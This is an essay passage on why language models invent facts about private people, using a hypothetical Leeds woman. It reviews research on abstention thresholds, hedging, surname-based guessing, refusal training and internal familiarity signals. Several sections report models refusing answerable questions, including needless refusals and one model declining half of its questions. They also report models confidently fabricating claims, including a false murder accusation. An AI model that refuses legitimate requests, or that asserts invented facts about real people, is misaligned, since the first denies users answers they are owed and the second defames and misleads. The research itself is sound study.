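A threshold is only useful if the model acts on it. Kalai and colleagues tested whether models do this with what they call open rubrics, questions that come with their own scoring rules. In February 2026 they ran 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

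The prompts offered a reward for abstaining, which is easier to understand than a penalty for errors. At t = 0.75, for example, a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the incentive is the same as at L = 3.

They also tried a simple way to catch hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, independently, then gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. This works because invented details tend to vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

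| Model | Share right, no penalty stated | The same, with the check | Score at a stated L of 1 | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the prompt stated no penalty, the check reduced both errors and the share of right answers, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt stated a penalty and the scoring applied it, the check improved every model's score.

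All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at L = 3 and at L = 9, so it would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The models were overconfident even about facts that somebody has written down, which suggests they would also be overconfident about people like Marta.

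The check would also do little to protect Marta from guesses based on group statistics, because these can be the same every time. A model that guesses her birthplace from her surname will probably say "Poland" both times and pass. The check can catch arbitrary guesses, such as a guess at her birthday, for which the model will probably give two different dates and abstain.

Some evidence suggests that models can abstain less when told to. On SimpleQA with no stated penalty, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of answers right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each wrong answer lost one point (L = 1), it would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and it overtook o4-mini.

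Moon found that smaller open models were much less responsive. He tested twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and added an instruction to the prompt to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At t = 0.75, this instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the stakes, so a chatbot that often says "I don't know" is not necessarily taking the stakes into account.

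A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the chance that each answer is right and withholding answers whose estimates fall below the cutoff. In Moon's tests this clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5, as long as the estimates came from similar questions. But when Moon tuned the estimates on ordinary trivia and applied them at t = 0.75 to questions about subjects ranging from popular to obscure, the system scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. The same could easily happen with Marta, because developers can check a model's accuracy much more easily on people with public records than on people without them.

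### How readers take a hedge

The middle position also depends on users noticing the odds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right, given only the question and the model's explanation. The answers came from three models that are now old. With the models' ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 75% to 78% using the models' own internal probabilities.

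Wording helped people judge how far to trust an answer. They trusted it least when it began "I am not sure", more when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates came much closer to the truth. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers.

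Hedges also affect how much people rely on a model. In the puzzle experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic and 36.4% when they were hedged. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it.

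But the choice of hedge matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "most likely" and 100% with "I know it's". Relying on an answer is all or nothing, so an 84% reliance rate isn't right for a claim just because the claim is about 80% likely. If the chatbot says that Marta was most likely born in Poland, most landlords may treat the matter as settled, including those asking about the 200 women who were born elsewhere.

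Leaving out the hedge is worse, because people rely on a plain answer even more than on an emphatic one, as Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They also found that bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than the same hedge in English, so a wording that works in one language may fail in another.

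Even a reader who notices the hedge has to guess what it means. The studies collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) put "likely" at about 70% to 72%. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A criminal conviction is rare, which would lower the reading, but also serious, which would raise it, so it's hard to predict what probability a landlord would infer from "may have a record".

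A percentage avoids this ambiguity, and models can apparently be trained to give one. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that training a model to give its confidence as a number worked about as well as training it to use words.

### "Probably Polish" or "most women with this name"?

"Probably Polish" is a poor answer, even for a hedge. It could refer to Marta's birthplace, citizenship or family, and a woman born in Bradford to Polish parents might be Polish only by family. It also leaves out that the model is guessing from her name alone.

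"Most women with this name here were born in Poland" is better on both counts. A model could also be 99% sure of that statement but only 80% sure that Marta was born in Poland, so at L = 9 it could make only the statement about the group. This could become a loophole, because a landlord will probably apply the statement to Marta anyway. If L is meant to cover the harm to her, it should apply to what the user is likely to conclude.

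None of these experiments compared statements about a person with statements about that person's group, so they don't show directly whether giving the basis of a guess makes users more careful. The closest evidence suggests it may not. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions whether they saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation at all, though their confidence did fall when the system's certainty was low. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, so the longer sentence about the group could even make the guess more convincing.

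The best wording probably combines the two and starts with the lack of information: "I have no information about her. About 80% of women in Leeds with names like hers were born in Poland." Users can then apply their own thresholds, which is an advantage when only they have anything to lose. In Marta's case it is also a weakness, because a landlord who applies his own threshold will use an L of 1. When an answer could seriously harm the person it describes, the developer has to decide whether the model should give the odds at all.

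### What abstaining costs

Defenders of guessing can object that a high threshold throws away many right answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that chose "Unknown" when a question offered it. When researchers removed that option and asked again, the models were right about 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The paper calls the original abstentions a bias rather than an inability. Under the threshold rule, whether the models should have answered depends on the penalty, L. At 66% accuracy, a model should answer if L is 1 but abstain if L is 3, so abstaining would be the better choice when the penalty is high, as with a question about somebody's conviction.

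Users, however, dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people in the United States rate a series of 18 replies from an AI system. People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. Hallucinations fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than the true answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, an occasional refusal without a reason scored 1.23. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised that to 1.91, but made no significant difference when refusals were frequent. People also did not think a system's other answers were more accurate because it sometimes refused.

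These were general-knowledge questions that had answers, and people might be more forgiving of a chatbot that won't guess about a stranger. Satisfaction is also a bad measure of L, since it leaves out everyone except the user. But satisfaction affects which chatbot people choose, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep L low. However, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), abstention can make users who see themselves as experts more receptive to a system's advice, while making others less receptive.

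### What a price leaves out

The opposite objection is that the rule allows wronging one person if the benefit to another is large enough. L is a ratio, so it falls when the benefit of a right answer rises. Suppose Marta's loss is 9 times the landlord's gain, and "Poland" therefore fails. If the answer becomes three times as valuable to the landlord, perhaps because he has many applicants, L drops to 3 and "Poland" passes. Marta's loss is the same, but she has less protection because someone else has more to gain, which is a strange reason to give her if she complains.

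Those who hold that a high probability does not amount to knowledge can also object that the lottery problem arises at any threshold below certainty. Hedging the answer addresses that objection fairly well, but neither hedging nor raising the threshold would satisfy Moss.

A defender of thresholds can reply that every policy, even silence, gives some weight to mistakes, and that it's better to state that weight than to hide it. This reply works well for birthplaces and pronunciations, where people mostly disagree about how much harm an error does. It is less convincing for criminal convictions. A developer could prevent the user's gain from lowering the threshold for such facts, or set L so high that the model never guesses. But neither limit comes from the formula. Someone must first decide that a landlord's convenience should never count against Marta's good name, and the reasons for that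 decision have to come from the arguments about knowledge or about wronging people.

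## What models say about people they have no record of

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that a model guesses about Marta Kowalczyk from what is common among people like her, much as Phelps's employer judges applicants by the true average of their group. But a model can also get the average wrong, or produce details unrelated to any group. Which of these happens depends a great deal on the kind of fact.

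### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model must get many facts that follow no pattern wrong, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof links writing statements to sorting them into valid and invalid. Half the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classed as valid if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise.

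The theorem relates the model's error rate in writing to its error rate in sorting:

writing errors ≥ 2 × (sorting errors) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The middle term is tiny when a question has few valid answers and many wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements that pass the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A pretrained model's error rate when writing statements is therefore at least about twice its error rate when sorting them.

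Suppose a person isn't in the training data, and the model gives each of 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Every date falls below the sorting test's cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is correct about the wrong dates but mistaken about the right one, which makes up half the test, so its sorting error is 50%. No date passes the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate of a model that picks a date at random is 364/365, also 99.7%.

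A second theorem shows that a pretrained model's error rate on facts with no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model has seen these birthdays, but their share indicates how many others it has not seen. This method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate how often the next item will be new. If one in five mentions of a birthday is the only mention of that person's birthday, then about one in five further mentions would probably concern somebody missing from the data. The model can only guess those people's birthdays. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound does not limit accuracy on them, and models rarely get them wrong.

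A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. One that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would poorly match training text that usually states a date. Later training can push a model in this direction, so the theorems apply to pretrained models and not to finished chatbots. They also don't explain every fabrication. Models are notorious for making up references, even though most publications are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

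A guessed birthday contains no information about Marta or about women called Kowalczyk. A date guessed for anyone else would be just as accurate, so the guess doesn't depend on her group and isn't statistical discrimination.

### Facts that a surname predicts

Birthplaces are different because they correlate with surnames. To test what models do with such a correlation, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated 20,000 fictional people and controlled how strong the correlation was. Each person had a full name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They tied each surname to a particular value, as if most people called Kowalczyk came from Kraków. A person got the value tied to their surname with probability ρ (rho), and otherwise got a random one. A surname is no help in predicting the value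 at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9 it gives the right answer slightly more than 90% of the time.

The researchers trained small models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each, and taught the models to answer questions about 5,000 of them. Then they asked the models about people who weren't in the training data. As ρ rose, the answers increasingly matched the value tied to the surname. This is the most direct evidence that a confabulated answer can be an inference from a group, because the models had no other information that could have produced the match.

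Wang and colleagues call the correlation spurious, because a surname doesn't cause a birthplace, and they count all these answers as hallucinations. But the inference was good, because at ρ = 0.9 about nine in ten new people from the same population would have fitted the pattern. Phelps would recognise this as a rational estimate from a true group average.

These estimates were hard to tell from memories. Wang and colleagues tried five methods of detecting hallucinations. Three use the model's word probabilities to measure its uncertainty, one uses its attention scores, and one is a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. To test them, the researchers changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data, creating strangers who shared a first name and surname with someone the model had read about. They then asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups. Some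 methods separated the people in the training data from the strangers well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The methods also failed on SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on their fictional people.

A mathematical model in the same paper explains why. In one region of the data, 99% of cases follow a pattern, and in another the answers are coin flips. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner that generalises well becomes almost as confident about new cases in the first region as about cases it was trained on. No confidence cutoff can therefore separate those new cases from the trained ones. A cutoff would work for a learner that memorised every example and ignored the pattern, but that learner would be useless on new cases.

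The learner's confidence is justified in that model because its guesses in the first region are right 99% of the time. Confidence reflects how likely an answer is to be right, and a good guess from a surname can be as likely to be right as a memory. So if someone thinks odds are not knowledge and wants Marta's chatbot to stay silent for that reason, they can't enforce this with a confidence threshold.

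### Training models to refuse

Developers can also teach a model to say "I don't know" by showing it examples. Wang and colleagues added questions about strangers to the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They drew the strangers' names from the same distribution as the known people's names, so that the models couldn't learn to refuse just because a name looked unusual.

When surnames were more strongly linked to attributes, the trained models refused less often to answer questions about people they hadn't been trained on, and they gave fewer correct answers about people they had been trained on. Almost all of the lost correct answers became unnecessary refusals rather than wrong answers, so the models were mixing up known and unknown people in both directions. The researchers tested models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training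 sets), and the larger ones had the same problem. Refusals also became rarer when the researchers tied an attribute to the wording of the question.

This suggests that refusal training works worst for people whose names are most revealing. A chatbot might learn to abstain when asked about a John Smith but still answer "Poland" when asked about Marta. However, even the largest of these models is tiny compared with commercial ones, and real surnames are rarely as informative as those at ρ = 0.9. Researchers have used abstention benchmarks to study the separate question of how well larger models recognise unknown people.

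### Models compared with census tables

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is a standard method for inferring race from real American names. It starts with the racial breakdown of each surname in census tables, then adjusts for where a person lives. Suppose that people with a certain surname are 60% White and 40% Black, and that a neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's White residents and six in 10,000 of its Black residents. The odds of White to Black are then 60 × 1 to 40 × 6, or 60 to 240, so someone with that surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being Black. BISG uses only these two group memberships, which makes it a good benchmark for a model that has no other information about a person.

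Dasanaike ran BISG on the same Florida voters as Gemini 3.0 Flash, using a version of the method that includes first and middle names.

| Voters correctly identified | Gemini 3.0 Flash | BISG with full names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| All four groups, equally weighted | 83.8% | 78.0% |

The last row favours Gemini because it weights each group equally, which a real electorate doesn't. If 65% of voters were White, 15% Black, 18% Hispanic and 2% Asian, the average would be 87.8% for Gemini and 87.5% for BISG. Gemini's guesses from names are therefore about as accurate overall as those of BISG, which is built on census tables, and they are wrong far less often for Black and Asian voters.

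Other models did less well. Dasanaike tested 35 on voters from four states, mostly letting them reason little or not at all before answering. Thirty beat the basic version of BISG, which uses only surnames and locations, in every state. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version that uses full names in all four.

Good guesses about individuals can also add up to accurate totals. When Dasanaike applied Gemini 3.0 Flash to whole voter rolls, the model's estimates of India's religious composition were off by an average of 0.3 percentage points. It put Armenia's Yezidi minority at 1.0% of the population, compared with 1.2% in the census. These results support the defenders of guessing, whose argument requires the model's averages to be roughly right. But the prompts asked for a classification, so the results don't show how often a chatbot guesses without being asked.

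### Invented authors

Guesses can also match a group well and still be wrong about nearly every member. *Dreaming Up Authors* gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and publication years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The prompt required a list of names and offered no way to abstain. The average error rate, counting both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for papers with at most two citations and between 17% and 36% for the most cited papers.

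The researchers used a program that sorts surnames into 12 ethnic groups to compare the invented names with those of real authors. Chinese names made up 16.2% of author names in their full set of 1.9 million papers and 17.3% of the invented ones, and the other groups were similarly close. The match was looser when they counted each different name only once. English and other Western names were then about 1.5 times as common as among real authors, while Russian names were only about 0.6 times as common because the models used a narrower range of them than the real literature contains.

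The models could have produced this match by assigning names at random in the right proportions, without guessing the right ethnicity for each paper. The number of authors they listed is better evidence of inference, because it varied with the paper. For papers with a single author, the models listed an average of 3.1 names in medicine, where papers typically have about five authors, and 2.1 in mathematics, where they typically have about two. Across all fields, they listed an average of 2.5 names for papers with one author and 10.0 for papers with eleven or more. Phelps's formula produces estimates like these when the signal is weak.

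The models may have known something about some of these papers. When GPT-4o had to pick the real author list out of four, it was right about 84% of the time even for papers with at most two citations, compared with 25% by chance. *Dreaming Up Authors* concludes that the model had stored more than it could recall. But the wrong lists were random names from the same field, and real colleagues probably look more like a team, which may explain part of the result. When the researchers swapped in a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance.

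### When an association overrides the record

In Phelps's formula, reliable information about an individual outweighs the group average. Language models sometimes follow an association even when they have information that contradicts it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions called Scientist QA. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In one example, the scientist did not formulate the theory of special relativity, and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because text about relativity often mentions him.

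The researchers tested four model families, each at two levels of reasoning. When the prompt contained only the two names and the description, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. With profiles of both scientists added, six of the eight setups made no errors.

Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions about the facts needed to choose between the two scientists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, answered both correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors, so missing knowledge can't explain most of its mistakes.

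Fame doesn't explain the errors either. All eight setups made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred famous names. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues infer that the errors come from more specific associations, such as those linking a person to an award or institution, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the training data to confirm it. Their questions are also about scientists with Wikipedia articles, so the results don't show how often models invent facts about people they have no record of.

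Wang and colleagues describe a similar error. One SimpleQA question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. A model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In Wikipedia, the term "computer scientist" is about eight times as closely associated with the ACM as with the American Academy.

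They used this measure of association, based on how often two terms appear in the same articles, to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models on all of SimpleQA, asking each question ten times. The more closely a model's usual answer was associated with the question, the higher the model rated its confidence and the more often it repeated the answer, even when the answer was wrong. On the two smaller models, they could also test the methods for detecting hallucinations. These became less accurate as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance for the fifth of questions with the strongest associations. This is weaker evidence about causes than Wang and colleagues' experiment with fictional people, because nobody can set the strength of a real association as they set ρ.

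A model that has read Marta's staff page could still base its answer on her surname, much as the woman at the Cosmos Club overlooked John Hope Franklin's suit. Phelps's theory doesn't justify either mistake.

### Exaggerated averages

Even a model with accurate averages can exaggerate them when it has to give a single answer. If it answers "Poland" for all thousand women in Marta's group, it is right 800 times, but its answers imply that none of them was born anywhere else. If it draws each answer at random, with an 80% chance of "Poland", it names Poland about as often as it should but is right only about 680 times, because many of its answers don't match the women they are about.

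Dasanaike found that models tend to choose the largest group too often when groups share names. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of voters White when set to reason at length, although only a quarter of them were. It got 33% right, compared with 73% when it didn't reason at all, so the names clearly contained information that it didn't use when it favoured the majority. Models can also be overconfident. GPT-4o's probabilities for Florida voters differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for BISG.

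Stories by older models exaggerated much more. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short stories from five 2023 models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts asked for American characters without mentioning race, and the researchers estimated race from the characters' first names. In stories about equals, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and the setting, compared with about 59% of the US population.

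The gap grew when the prompt asked for a star student who helps a struggling one. Maria, the most common Hispanic name, was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, a ratio of 37 to 1. Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. Any real difference in school results between these groups is nowhere near that large. Aigner and Cain would call this a false stereotype rather than statistical discrimination.

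Those models are now obsolete, and the evidence since then is mixed. The invented authors came from newer models, and their ethnic mix was close to reality. But *Who is feared and who is protected?*, a 2026 audit of how a model portrays migrants, cites research that found too few characters from the "Global Majority" (roughly, the non-Western world), with too many of those in subordinate roles. It also cites a study of how some groups are unequally cast as criminals, including by migration background. Writing a story is a different task from listing a paper's authors, so a model could be accurate at one and still rely on stereotypes in the other.

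### Why a model might call a stranger a murderer

Models have accused unknown men of murder. ChatGPT, for example, falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had killed two of his sons. Population statistics would never lead a model to make such a claim, because very few men are murderers.

One possible explanation is that criminals are much more common in news reports than in life, so rates in the text can't be projected onto real people (the problem of projectability). Suppose that 3% of the paragraphs that give a private man's full name and home town are about murderers, but only one man in 50,000 is a murderer (both figures are invented). If a model described 1,000 unknown men in the same proportions as the text, it would call about 30 of them murderers, and almost certainly all 30 would be innocent.

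Models predict each word from the words before it, which could make the result more elaborate. After "was convicted of", the most likely continuation is a crime, followed by a victim and a prison sentence. Each word may be a reasonable prediction even though the whole paragraph describes something that almost never happens. The exact length of the prison sentence follows no pattern, like a person's birthday, so the model can only make it up. This explanation fits how pretraining works, but none of the experiments above tests it.

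If a model is equally likely to write such a paragraph about any unknown man, the claim is false and damaging but not discriminatory. If it does so more often for men with foreign names, the name is affecting the accusation, and the studies of stories give some reason to check for this. Even then, no true group average would justify calling any of these men a murderer.

Matching a base rate doesn't make an accusation reasonable either. Suppose a chatbot attributes a criminal conviction to 20 of the thousand women in Marta's group, chosen at random. The total is right, since 2% of the women have one. But each of the 20 has only a 2% chance of having a conviction, so on average fewer than one of the accusations would be true. Someone following Phelps's reasoning would give every woman the same 2% chance and accuse nobody. A developer who checked only the proportions in the chatbot's answers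 would miss this error.

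## Whether models can tell that a person is unknown to them

A chatbot needs an internal signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones if it is to answer questions about famous people but not about people it has no record of. A confidence threshold needs such a signal too. Researchers have found these signals in several models, but they don't always determine what the model writes.

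### Signals for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested small open models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate directions, to look for directions that were active for only one of the two groups.

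Researchers found some directions in a model's activations that distinguish known from unknown subjects across all four kinds of subject. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction is active on "LeBron James" and another on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. Misspelling a famous name as "Michael Joordan" is enough to activate the direction for unknown subjects.

Strengthening the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could even make it decline a question about a well-known player. Removing that direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Because the directions came from a version of Gemma without chat training, pretraining seems to produce a signal of familiarity that later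 training connects to saying "I don't know".

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, declines to answer by default. Patterns of internal activity that promote an answer like "I can't say" are active whenever the text has the format of a conversation with an assistant. Any name also tends to activate patterns for unfamiliar names. A famous name activates further patterns that suppress all of these, and the model answers. Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers activated the patterns for a known answer, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

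But a model can have learned a person's name without having learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the patterns for known names were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline that question too. If Marta shared her name with a well-known singer, the same mechanism could lead a model to answer questions about her. This mechanism is only part of the explanation, since activating the patterns for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

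Under the definition Ferrando and colleagues used, Marta would count as known if a model correctly guessed two facts about her from her name. They acknowledge that lucky guesses may have put some subjects in the wrong group. Informative surnames undermined both hallucination detection and refusal training in the experiments with fictional people, and nobody has shown that the familiarity signal works better with a surname like Kowalczyk.

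### Why models answer anyway

A model can contain a signal that it lacks an answer and still give one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this happens in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which either have no definite answer or depend on information missing from the accompanying text.

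Before a model writes anything, it assigns a score to every possible next word. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best-scoring word that would begin an ordinary answer with the best-scoring word that would begin an abstention:

margin = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining)

A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote 97.6% of the time. The margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, so the models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer. Yet they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

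To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once while pushing every gate to open and once while pushing every gate to close. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. The components whose gates resisted the push were the ones that mattered to the decision, typically about 5% of the total.

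Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the model than those that favour abstaining. The later components are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying their output up to threefold cut unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying it a thousandfold did not eliminate unwarranted answers.

Reading these components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' activity, and it correctly determined whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than when the models' own margins were used. Needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful but unused information about the gaps in their knowledge, and a developer could recover some of it.

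This pattern seems to conflict with the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default unless a familiar name overrides that default. However, both the models and the questions were different. A question can be unanswerable even though everything in it is familiar, and that familiarity might push a model towards answering early on. A signal that detects unanswerable questions may not respond to a question about Marta's birthplace, because that question has an answer and her surname makes one answer likely.

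### Obscure and non-existent subjects

Models may be more likely to give false answers about things they know slightly than about things they don't know at all. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes, as part of a larger benchmark, questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, with the same wording for both. The obscure items included works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves just enough to prompt a guess.

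They didn't test people, but the same explanation would apply. A model can't distinguish a real woman who never appears in its training data from an invented one, so a Marta with no record should resemble the invented examples. A woman with a staff page and a race result resembles the obscure painting. If the pattern holds for people, a chatbot is more likely to make false statements about her than about Marta, even though it has read something about her.

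Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, seem to disagree. They generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "Battle for Wagner", and checked that none appeared in a very large collection of text. Models that abstained more on these names also tended to abstain more on rare real concepts, with a correlation of 0.755. For common concepts, the correlation was only 0.322. They conclude that non-existent concepts can be used as a substitute for rare ones.

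The two results are compatible, because two rates can be correlated even if one is always lower than the other. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented items, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of obscure real ones. The correlation is perfect, but every model abstains 30 percentage points less often on the obscure items. A developer who tested models only on invented names could therefore learn which ones are more cautious and still underestimate how often they misdescribe people with a small online presence.

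PhantomBench also shows that the form of the question matters. Jung and Gonen found that six widely used open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was much larger in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. With little reasoning, it treated 4.7% of invented events, works and places as real when asked whether they existed, but gave a location or similar answer 80.4% of the time when asked where they were.

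Asking a model "Where was Marta Kowalczyk born?" likewise encourages it to name a place, while asking "Do you have any information about Marta Kowalczyk of Leeds?" does not. A developer could make the model answer the second question before the first. This might not help much with small models, since Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when they asked whether it was sure it knew a subject it didn't know. It is also uncertain whether this works for questions about people, because Jung and Gonen removed people's names from one of their sources.

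An abstention can contain a false claim. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained errors. For example, a chatbot might say that it knows nothing about Marta Kowalczyk of Leeds, but add that a dentist of that name practises in Bradford. Most tests would count this as an abstention even if the dentist didn't exist.

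### What too much caution costs

A model can avoid nearly all false statements by declining to answer nearly every question. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models from 2025 or earlier to describe randomly chosen subjects from Wikidata, including people, and to give three facts about each. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Comparing GPT-5 mini with the older GPT-4.1 mini shows that this caution can have drawbacks.

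| Model | Declined | Described the right subject | Described something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 mini gave far fewer wrong descriptions, but also far fewer right ones. Under the scoring rule for thresholds, it scores higher only when the error penalty, L, is above about 1.8, so it would be the better choice for questions about convictions but not for trivia. The comparison is rough, since the two models may not know the same things, and both also got many specific facts wrong.

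Everything in Wikidata has a record of some kind, so a model that refuses to answer in this test could be withholding real knowledge, whereas a model that declines to say where Marta was born would withhold only a guess. Caution therefore does harm mainly on questions about people the model knows something about, so a developer can't simply make it decline more often.

### The newest models

Current models are much better at this than those of a year ago. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 difficult factual questions to models without web access and told them to answer only if confident. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it sets L at 1. In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8.

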